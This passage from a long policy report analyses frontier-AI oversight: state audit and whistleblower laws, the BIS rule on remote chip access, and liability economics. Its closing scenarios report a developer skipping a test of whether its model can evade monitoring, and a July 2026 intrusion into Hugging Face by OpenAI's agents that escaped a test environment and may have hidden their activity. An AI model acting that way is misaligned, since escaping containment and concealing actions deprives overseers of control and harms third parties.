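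The wording could also lead to lawsuits. The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, although the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at that law. AB 1405 would probably survive because it regulates auditors, and SB 813 probably would too because it is voluntary. The ban would clearly cover two proposals in Newsom's order, on-site IVOs and compulsory verification. A state law that only required a kill switch might survive because the list of preempted subjects does not include shutdown powers, but a requirement for an IVO to test the switch probably would not.

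### After the November elections

The proposals in Newsom's order need new legislation to become duties for developers. California's next governor takes office in January 2027 and could keep or withdraw the order, including the May deadline for the IVO criteria. If the governor withdrew it, SB 813 would still require GovOps to publish the criteria by January 1, 2028.

If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September, Random Lengths News reported that he had rejected calls for new AI regulation. Unless a federal law displaces them first, the Illinois audits will begin in 2028, and each developer will choose its own auditor.

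## Customer checks return through export controls, 2026

The frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted in 2025 and 2026 impose duties on developers, and none requires compute providers to check their customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department brought the checks back, this time to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting advanced AI chips that American export law keeps them from buying freely.

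The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips sent anywhere else "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rentals. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, where new data centers sold computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

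The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made some licenses to sell chips to China conditional on customer checks to guard against remote access. The November rule extends such checks to data centers in other countries.

### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on Monday, November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. Law firms give different dates for the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it was issued on November 15, a Sunday, but VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that the department announced the restrictions on the Monday. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)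 gives November 19, the publication date. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), written after publication, confirms that the rule took effect on the 19th.

The public has 60 days from publication to comment, until January 18, 2027. That day is a federal holiday, which probably explains why the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as January 19. Because this is an interim final rule, companies must already follow it while BIS considers the comments.

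A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. TPP, short for total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts. BIS decides on applications case by case.

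Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 chips to a data center in Japan. It must obtain and keep records of information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. If the data center refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker must either resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a license. A data center that has promised its customers confidentiality may have to renegotiate those terms before it can buy more chips.

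Even if the sale needs no license, the server maker must warn the data center that it will need a license if it later provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. BIS treats such a change of use as a new transfer of the chips. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that the rule does not exempt foreign data centers run by American companies.

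According to an advisory published on Mondaq (2026) shortly before the rule, operators that only hosted other companies' servers may have assumed that export controls did not apply to them. The advisory puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an unlicensed sale of $20 million in chips, that could be $40 million. SB 1047's maximum for a cluster operator's first violation was $50,000.

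BIS adds up the computing power across linked data centers, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources and workloads as a single system, and a digital connection is enough. BIS also counts indirect use, so the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to it.

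**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products and posts. A Chinese shop could rent 5,000 chips in Japan to decide which shoes to show each visitor, but not to write descriptions of the shoes, because the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. The supplier would have trouble telling these uses apart if it had promised not to look at its customer's data.

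Data centers already above the threshold before the rule's publication have a 90-day period, ending February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline could face future export restrictions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so they could lose their supply of new chips.

Separately, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a high risk that someone there will divert them. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report.

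### What 12 million TPP amounts to

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so the result is about 16,000 either way. SB 1047 left room for a dispute over which precision to count, and this measure avoids it. The National Law Review uses the more exact figure of 15,832 for an H100:

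12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center therefore exceeds the threshold when restricted companies have access to 758 H100s. The number is smaller for newer chips.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
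| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

If BIS never raises the threshold, it will cover customers with fewer and fewer chips.

SB 1047 covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is 100 million trillion. Counting 16-bit operations:

100,000,000 × 16 = 1.6 billion TPP

1.6 billion ÷ 12 million = about 133

California's threshold was thus about 133 times as high, or about 67 times if one counts 8-bit operations. One reason is that the bill was meant to find customers who might train a model with 10^26 operations. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take more than a decade to do that:

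758 × 4 × 10^14 = about 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years

BIS is trying to limit how much computing power restricted companies have, whether or not they train a frontier model. It already requires a license to send advanced chips to them anywhere outside the United States, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. An allowance of 757 rented H100s is generous compared with that rule. In a year, those chips could perform nearly 10^25 operations, roughly the threshold at which the EU's AI Act generally treats a model as posing systemic risk.

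SB 1047's threshold also applied to the speed of the whole cluster, including chips the customer wasn't using, while BIS's applies only to the computing power available to restricted companies. A data center with 100,000 H100s can therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding the BIS threshold, while one with only 800 would exceed it by renting them all to Chinese companies.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now formally rescinded, allowed more than twice as much without a license. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put that allowance at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. But the old allowance applied to chips shipped to a buyer, while the new threshold applies to what restricted companies can rent. A Japanese data center with no restricted customers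 can therefore order 10,000 chips without a license under this control.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS previously advised companies that selling computing power was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law to do this.

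The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS released its rule. Four days before the release, three committee chairmen, including Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked Congress to add the bill to the annual defense legislation (National Herald, *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*).

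In the rule, BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). This argument is strongest when a supplier has not yet shipped the chips, because BIS is then attaching a condition to an export, and export rules often depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The argument is weaker for chips that have been in a foreign data center for two years, because only the service changes when the operator signs a new customer. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would exempt existing data centers from. A court might therefore uphold the duties on suppliers and strike down some of those on operators.

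BIS also reinterpreted its October 2023 rule. It now maintains that the rule has always required a license for chips if a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS says companies that violated this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". The National Law Review ridicules the interpretation as retroactive. A company that relied on BIS's advice about cloud services has a reasonable complaint, since it could now have to report conduct it thought was legal. Passing the Remote Access Security Act could settle what BIS may do from then on, but it might not resolve these older cases.

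Neither the rule nor BIS's interpretation of the older one covers data centers inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. The Cloud Security Act, introduced on June 26, 2026, would partly address this. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains that current law prevents cloud companies from giving the government their customers' records or content, which makes them hesitate to report suspicious customers. The bill, proposed by Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would let these companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with U.S. adversaries.

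Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the lawmakers' explanation of how it works mentions only voluntary reports. Providers can't report on customers they haven't checked, and they may not want to lose business by reporting a customer. The banks' record before 1985 suggests that companies may report little without the threat of a penalty.

### Which customers the checks would identify

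BIS justifies the rule partly by the danger that advanced computing will speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction or aid cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 1047 listed both kinds of attack among its critical harms, but it decided which customers to check by how much computing power was involved, while BIS mainly uses nationality. The table shows how the new control applies to six hypothetical customers.

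| Customer | Treatment under the new control |
|---|---|
| Beijing company renting 1,000 H100s in Japan | License needed |
| Singapore company renting 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for the Beijing company | License needed if the supplier or operator knows about the arrangement |
| Beijing company renting 700 H100s in a large Japanese data center with no other restricted customers | Data center should identify it, but no license needed |
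| British company with British owners renting 100,000 H100s in Norway | Data center checks its ownership, no license needed |
| Beijing company renting 100,000 H100s in Texas | Not covered |
| American company renting 100,000 H100s in Texas | Not covered |

The last row matters most for safety. A hundred thousand H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, yet this rule does not require the data center in Texas to find out who is using them. The rule would miss a criminal group with an American shell company, as well as an honest start-up that California did not know was a frontier developer. SB 1047's customer checks were designed to find such developers, and the new rule has no equivalent.

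The fifth row is stranger because the Beijing company can rent far more computing power in Texas than in Japan without triggering the control. Closing this gap would require domestic customer checks, such as those the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never completed.

For customers it does cover, the rule goes further than SB 1047. It requires data centers to check for indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

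A restricted company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. It would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the number that triggers the rule at a single site. If the company used less than half of each data center, BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule would not apply either. Training one model across ten sites would be hard, but the company could run ten separate projects. To detect this, the data centers or their suppliers would have to compare customer lists, as Egan and Heim had wanted providers to do.

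Some of the records could help a safety regulator. The monthly reports on American-owned recipients in the five countries must identify the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, and their TPP. If an American developer were building a cluster of 50,000 B200s in Malaysia, an official could learn about it from these reports before training began. License applications could also show which restricted companies were renting large amounts of computing power and where.

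Neither source would give the regulator much information about the model. Greenberg Traurig says data centers' checks cover the technologies and end uses involved as well as the parties, but the checks are meant to find links to restricted countries. A data center that learned a British company was training an AI model would have little reason under the rule to ask about safety tests. The training reports in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have given officials more information.

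State agencies would also have trouble getting the customer information, because suppliers and data centers hold most of it and the law firms describe no duty to share it with states. A federal safety regulator would be better placed, since the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security would work in the same department as BIS and the two offices could arrange to compare records. But neither office would have records on American customers who rent chips in the United States.

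### Objections from industry, and the case for the rule

Many early criticisms come from law firms that advise chip and data center companies. Holland & Knight describes a significant new compliance burden at every level of the supply chain. These firms earn money by helping companies comply, so they have some reason to emphasize the difficulty, but the rule does seem harder to follow than one would expect from its threshold.

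A data center has to add up the computing power that all its restricted customers can use. If 500 Chinese-owned start-ups each rent two H100s, together they have 1,000 and exceed the threshold, so the data center has to know who owns even its small customers. Internet companies similarly complained that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was too broad. BIS could reduce the burden by letting data centers ignore customers below a certain size, but a restricted company might then divide its order among many small accounts.

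The cost of checks is easier to justify for a single large customer. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $13.3 million a year, and a provider signing that contract probably wants to know who will pay. Tracing the customer's owners through several countries would take more work, though the provider could require the customer to supply the documents.

Some terms are also vague. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specifically define the "significant" amount of computing power for which an existing data center needs a license, although it seems to mean anything above 12 million TPP. The wording on indirect use causes more trouble because a French developer that rents 1,000 chips and sells its finished model to one Chinese company appears to be "providing" a model to a restricted company, even if that company never uses the rented chips. BIS could fix this in the final rule by covering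 only models that customers train mainly for restricted companies.

Suppliers also worry about trust. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act, a separate bill that would put tracking mechanisms on exported chips. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warned that rushing to require unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. The complaint about untested technology doesn't apply to BIS's rule, which relies on paperwork. Foreign data centers may still dislike telling American suppliers about their customers, and some may look for chips that American export law doesn't cover.

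VOA reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman also objected, accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and saying the measures violated understandings between the two countries. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that federal agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

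Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying that China had exploited the loopholes in export controls "for years". His argument is persuasive because restricting sales achieves little if the same companies can rent the same chips abroad. The administration weakened that argument somewhat in December 2025, when it approved the sale of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China. Supporters could reply that a license lets the government set conditions on each sale, whereas it had no such control over rentals.

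The rule also addresses an old objection to customer checks, that customers will move to a country without them. BIS attaches the duty to the chips, so it applies in almost any country outside the United States that receives them. BIS has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, tighter limits on chip exports to those countries, or penalties for the companies involved. A data center that expects to replace its chips every few years has a strong reason to comply, even if American officials never visit it.

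## How the measures depend on one another and on liability

Audits, customer checks and whistleblower channels cost money whether or not a disaster happens. If the threat of lawsuits made developers careful enough, a state could do without them. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four things that decide whether that threat is enough:

- who knows more about the risk, the firm or the government
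- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether anyone would sue it
- what each system costs to run.

### Shavell's model

Shavell put the middle two conditions into a formal model, which he published as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). A firm spends an amount x on care, and this lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best if the firm chooses the x that makes x + p(x)h as small as possible. But a firm with assets y, facing a probability q of a lawsuit after an accident, will instead minimize:

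x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm spends too little on care unless a lawsuit is certain and it can pay in full.

Regulators can't see how dangerous each firm is, so they set one standard for all firms, based on the average. The safest firms then spend too much on safety and the most dangerous spend too little.

The working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives an example in which firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, a regulator would make every firm spend $86.12 on care.

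| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method, if only one applies | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, combining a standard with liability works better than either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms exceed it. In the bottom row, that fear is so weak that no firm does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing.

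SB 53 fits Shavell's model awkwardly because each large developer writes its own standard. In the model, a firm with that freedom would write down the care it already planned to take, so a duty to follow the document would not make it more careful. In practice, though, a framework lets outsiders see what the company has promised and binds the company later, when a deadline or a competitor gives it a reason to cut a test.

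### Applying the four conditions to frontier AI

Developers know their models better than any agency does, which favors liability over regulation. But officials may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon. Shavell extended his model to cover a danger that only the regulator understands. If firms underestimate the danger, regulation becomes more valuable. If they overestimate it, liability alone may already make them more careful than necessary. Some risks of frontier AI may be unclear to both developers and regulators, which weakens both liability and regulation.

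**Ability to pay.** Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause $500 billion of harm, and injured people would have a 50 percent chance of winning damages. The developer would act as if the harm were 0.5 × $50 billion = $25 billion, 5 percent of the true figure. A court could make up for the lawsuits that fail by doubling the damages in those that succeed, but it can't collect money that the company doesn't have.

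Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it would owe. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this as one of three reasons that frontier developers invest too little in safety, along with racing between companies and the slow pace of regulation. One remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums make a company pay for expected losses in advance, but a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it. To cover a $100 billion loss with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 million a year. The insurer would also have a reason to ask for an audit before setting the price. Estimating the probability would be hard, though, because there have been too few AI disasters to give insurers much data.

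*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons why a careless developer might avoid paying damages. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which developer's. The developer, a company that fine-tuned the model and the user may all blame one another. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. Somebody would almost certainly sue after a catastrophe that killed dozens of people, so for the disasters in these bills the harder problem is proving what the developer did wrong.

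**Administrative cost.** Shavell thought liability had an advantage in administrative cost because courts get involved only after harm, while regulation costs money every year. But each lawsuit is expensive. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), victims receive about half of the money that courts award in such cases, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. The ten $5 million audits imagined earlier would cost $50 million a year. About $250 million of a $500 million judgment, which is about the smallest that SB 1047's property damage threshold would have produced, would go to fees and other costs. On these figures, audits would be cheaper to run only if such judgments came more often than once in five years. However, administrative savings matter much less than the harm itself, some of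 which audits might prevent.

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should fill gaps and support regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main policy problem. His position is strongest for harms that a developer could pay for, since the developer then has a reason to use everything it knows to prevent them, including things no regulator would think to ask about. It is much weaker for harms too large for the developer to pay for, which are the ones that justify special laws for frontier AI.

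### How the measures help one another

Audit laws apply to developers that the state already knows about. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration of frontier models as part of what governments need before they can make or apply detailed rules. A register contains only the companies that come forward, unless officials have another source to compare it with. Customer checks could supply one. They could also help auditors compare a developer's account of its training runs with a cloud company's records of how many chips the developer rented and when.

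Employees can tell an auditor what the documents omit, such as that someone reran a test because the first result was bad. But SB 53 does not protect reports to an outside auditor. An engineer in San Francisco who answers an Illinois auditor's questions frankly might have no protection under California law unless she also reported the problem to the Attorney General or a manager.

The auditor's staff have a similar problem, since legislators cut outside assessors from SB 53's whistleblower clause. An outside tester who notices a danger outside her contract's scope therefore depends on her employer, whose client may be the company she is worried about. Restoring protection for outside assessors would connect audits and whistleblower rules with little added burden.

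Public compute could help train auditors, who are scarce. Computing costs are a minor obstacle for a firm with paying clients. The week-long study of a large published model described earlier would cost about $21,500, or 0.4 percent of a $5 million audit fee. A public cluster would make more difference to students and university groups that have no clients yet. It could also support assessors who don't rely on developers for income, although they would still need permission to examine unpublished models.

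All this evidence can be used in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a company breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards can matter too, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a federal standards agency. Courts ask what a reasonable company would do, not only what most companies do, so a company can't excuse lax practices by showing that they are common in its industry. An audit report would show how far a company had departed from such a standard, and the Cato Institute expects the audits in the September White House accord to help courts distinguish negligence from an accident.

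### What two checks cost a careless developer

Suppose that a developer skips a safety test it had promised to run. An auditor has a 30 percent chance of discovering this, and there is a 20 percent chance that an employee reports it. If the two chances are independent, the violation stays hidden only when both checks fail:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

The maximum penalty in Illinois for a repeat violation is $3 million. If discovery always led to that penalty, the expected cost to the developer would be:

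0.44 × $3 million = $1.32 million

The probabilities are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. If skipping the test saved $2 million, a company that cared only about money would skip it unless the penalty exceeded about $4.5 million.

Audits and whistleblower protection may not be independent checks. They overlap if employees mostly report what an auditor would have found anyway, and they complement each other if employees report what is missing from the documents the auditor reviews.

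| How the checks relate | Chance that both succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never catch the same violation | 0 | 0.50 | $1.50 million |
| Independent | 0.06 | 0.44 | $1.32 million |
| Some positive correlation | 0.13 | 0.37 | $1.11 million |
| Employees report only what the auditor also finds | 0.20 | 0.30 | $0.90 million |

A shared safety framework is one likely cause of positive correlation. Imagine that half of all developers write specific frameworks, which give the auditor a 50 percent chance of success and the employee 35 percent. The other half write vague ones, which reduce the chances to 10 and 5 percent. The averages are still 30 and 20 percent, but the results are very different:

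Specific framework: 1 − (0.50 × 0.65) = 0.675, or an expected penalty of about $2.03 million

Vague framework: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, or an expected penalty of $435,000

The average chance of discovery across all developers is 41 percent, only slightly lower than in the independent case. The average doesn't show the problem, which is that the developer with the vague framework faces about a fifth of the other's expected penalty.

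Damages can change the calculation much more. Assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the skipped test leads to a disaster costing $50 billion. The developer could pay $10 billion of that, and a court would hold it liable half the time:

0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 million

Adding the expected penalty from the independent case brings the developer's expected payment to $6.32 million, so skipping the test no longer saves money. But the expected harm to everyone is 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million, about eight times that payment. If the disaster cost $500 million instead, expected damages would be only $250,000, and the developer would still save money by skipping the test.

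The auditor and the employee can also make a lawsuit easier to win. Suppose that the developer ignores their warning, the $50 billion disaster follows, and their evidence raises the chance of liability from 50 to 80 percent. Before anyone knows whether the checks will succeed, that evidence adds:

0.44 × 0.001 × 0.3 × $10 billion = $1.32 million

This happens to equal the expected penalty, so in this example half of the deterrent effect of discovery comes from the lawsuit it could support. A state that adopted audits and whistleblower protection but abolished liability would lose that half of the deterrent.

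### How the measures can undermine one another

**Credit for passing an audit.** Developers have asked what a good audit would gain them in court, and economists disagree about what it should. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) note that courts make mistakes, so even careful companies can lose lawsuits, and fear of this discourages useful activity. They argue that government can sometimes do better by learning in advance how risky companies are and setting standards. Complying with those standards would block lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce penalties in others.

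Their argument holds only if the standard reflects real information about risk. A favorable audit under Illinois law shows only that a company followed the statute and its own framework, which is a weak basis for protecting it in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, and they advise legislatures to be careful about changing this.

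The same $50 billion disaster shows the danger. Leave out the employee, and suppose that a favorable audit reduces the chance of liability from 50 to 30 percent, while a critical audit that the company ignores raises it to 80 percent. If the auditor catches 10 percent of violations, the developer's expected cost is:

Damages: $10 million × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) = $3.5 million

Penalty: 0.1 × $3 million = $0.3 million

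The total is $3.8 million, compared with $5 million without an audit, so the audit has made carelessness cheaper. With these numbers, an auditor has to catch at least a quarter of violations before auditing with credit deters more than liability alone. The credit in California's SB 813 is vaguer and probably much smaller, but the same problem would grow if a legislature strengthened the credit before anyone knew how good the audits were.

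**Fear of creating evidence.** A more serious problem, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities may produce a document that a future plaintiff can use against it. Liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to do both. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate.

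Audits only partly solve this problem, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't object when the company skips a test it never promised to run. Employees may help, since an engineer could testify that managers refused to let her run the test. That would make deliberate ignorance riskier, but only if she was willing to come forward.

**Confidentiality.** Developers are more likely to give auditors candid documents if the contents stay private, but privacy limits what the public and the courts learn. The FRONTIER Act compromises by giving officials the full report and the public a redacted one. Even then, a developer might worry that officials would use the report against it. Some developers will accept that risk only if refusing an audit would be worse for them, which is an argument for making audits compulsory.

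The safety framework determines what an auditor examines and which broken promises most employees can safely report. A court may also use it to judge whether the company was careful. If the framework omits a danger, all three checks may miss it. SB 813 could create a similar dependence between audits. According to Mondaq, the state must let companies reuse reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, after checking for gaps. This saves money and spares scarce auditors from repeating work, but an error in the original report could carry over into the next one.

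A few checks do not depend on the framework. For example, covered employees can report dangers that don't break any rule, and outside evaluators can choose their own tests.

### An unknown developer rents compute

A start-up in San Francisco has no revenue and has never attracted attention. It spends about $139 million to rent 100,000 H100s in a California data center for a month, and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations.

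The start-up is now a frontier developer under SB 53, but the state has no reason to know that it exists. It is too small to need a safety framework or an audit, and it faces no fine if it never publishes the required basic report. Neither the voluntary White House accord nor the new export rule covers the start-up. As the Cato Institute points out, the accord binds only the companies that signed it.

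Data center records and a register would each be much less useful alone. SB 1047's customer checks would have put the start-up in the data center's records, but officials would have seen those records only if they asked. A register of the kind Hadfield discusses would have given them a reason to ask, because they could then have contacted any company that appeared in the records but not in the register.

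That leaves the start-up's employees. SB 53 protects a safety engineer from retaliation if she reports a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but her employer does not have to offer an anonymous channel. Liability is also weak because the start-up may own little besides the model after spending its investors' money on chips. In Shavell's terms, its assets would then be close to zero, so it would have almost nothing to lose from a lawsuit.

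### A known developer breaks its own framework

A large developer promises in its framework that, before employees start using each new model, it will test whether the model can evade monitoring. In March, with a competitor about to release a similar model, managers skip the test.

The laws of 2025 and 2026 handle this case best. Skipping the test violates SB 53, and any employee who reasonably believes that the company broke the law can report it the same day under California's general whistleblower law. An Illinois auditor would also have a good chance of finding the gap, though perhaps not until the following year. Publishing a statement that the test had been run would be a separate violation. If the model later caused harm, injured people would have strong evidence that the company ignored a precaution it had considered necessary.

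Customer checks add nothing, because the state already knows who the developer is. Public compute adds little unless outsiders can access the model.

If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor and most employees would probably have had no violation to report, though a safety engineer could still have warned the Attorney General of a catastrophic risk.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

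The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents is the closest these laws have come to a real test. OpenAI was a known developer with a published framework, and no person had ordered the attack.

Only California's law was in force at the time. The table assumes that all the duties in the three state laws had applied.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the state | Within 15 days, if the intrusion was a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours, if it met the law's definition | Within 72 hours, if it met the law's definition |
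| Safety framework | OpenAI had to follow its own | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly check of compliance with the law and the framework |
| Protection for an employee who had warned of the danger | Safety staff, if they foresaw a catastrophe | None in the act, but the general labor law covers dangers to public safety | Whistleblower section in the act |

It is doubtful that California required a report. Nobody was injured, which rules out SB 53's category for loss of control, and the harm was far below the level of a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agents hid their activity from OpenAI, the intrusion might qualify. OpenAI could reply that the agents were in a test, but the exception covers only tests designed to provoke such deception.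 The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois would have helped only if the intrusion counted as an incident there, which is just as doubtful wherever their definitions follow California's.

*Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The intrusion supports this conclusion because officials could have learned from it that a developer's test environment had failed, well before a similar failure hurt anyone.

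An Illinois auditor would have checked whether OpenAI had kept its framework's promises about containing models during tests and internal use. If the framework required only reasonable precautions, the auditor might have found no violation despite the break-in. An engineer who noticed the weakness beforehand might have prevented the break-in by reporting it, but California would have protected her only if she foresaw a catastrophe or if the weakness broke a law or a published promise.

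Customer checks and public compute would probably have made no difference. Liability suits this case unusually well because the victim knew who had caused the harm and OpenAI could afford to pay for it. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar case, in which a computer worm escapes from a developer's test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if it had been careless.

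Hugging Face might still have had trouble winning a lawsuit. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely economic losses, and the company would have had to show what precaution OpenAI failed to take. Ramakrishnan proposes changing both rules. Courts would allow claims for economic harm when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, and they would let such a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue without first obtaining the developer's internal records, so it would have less need for an auditor's or whistleblower's help.
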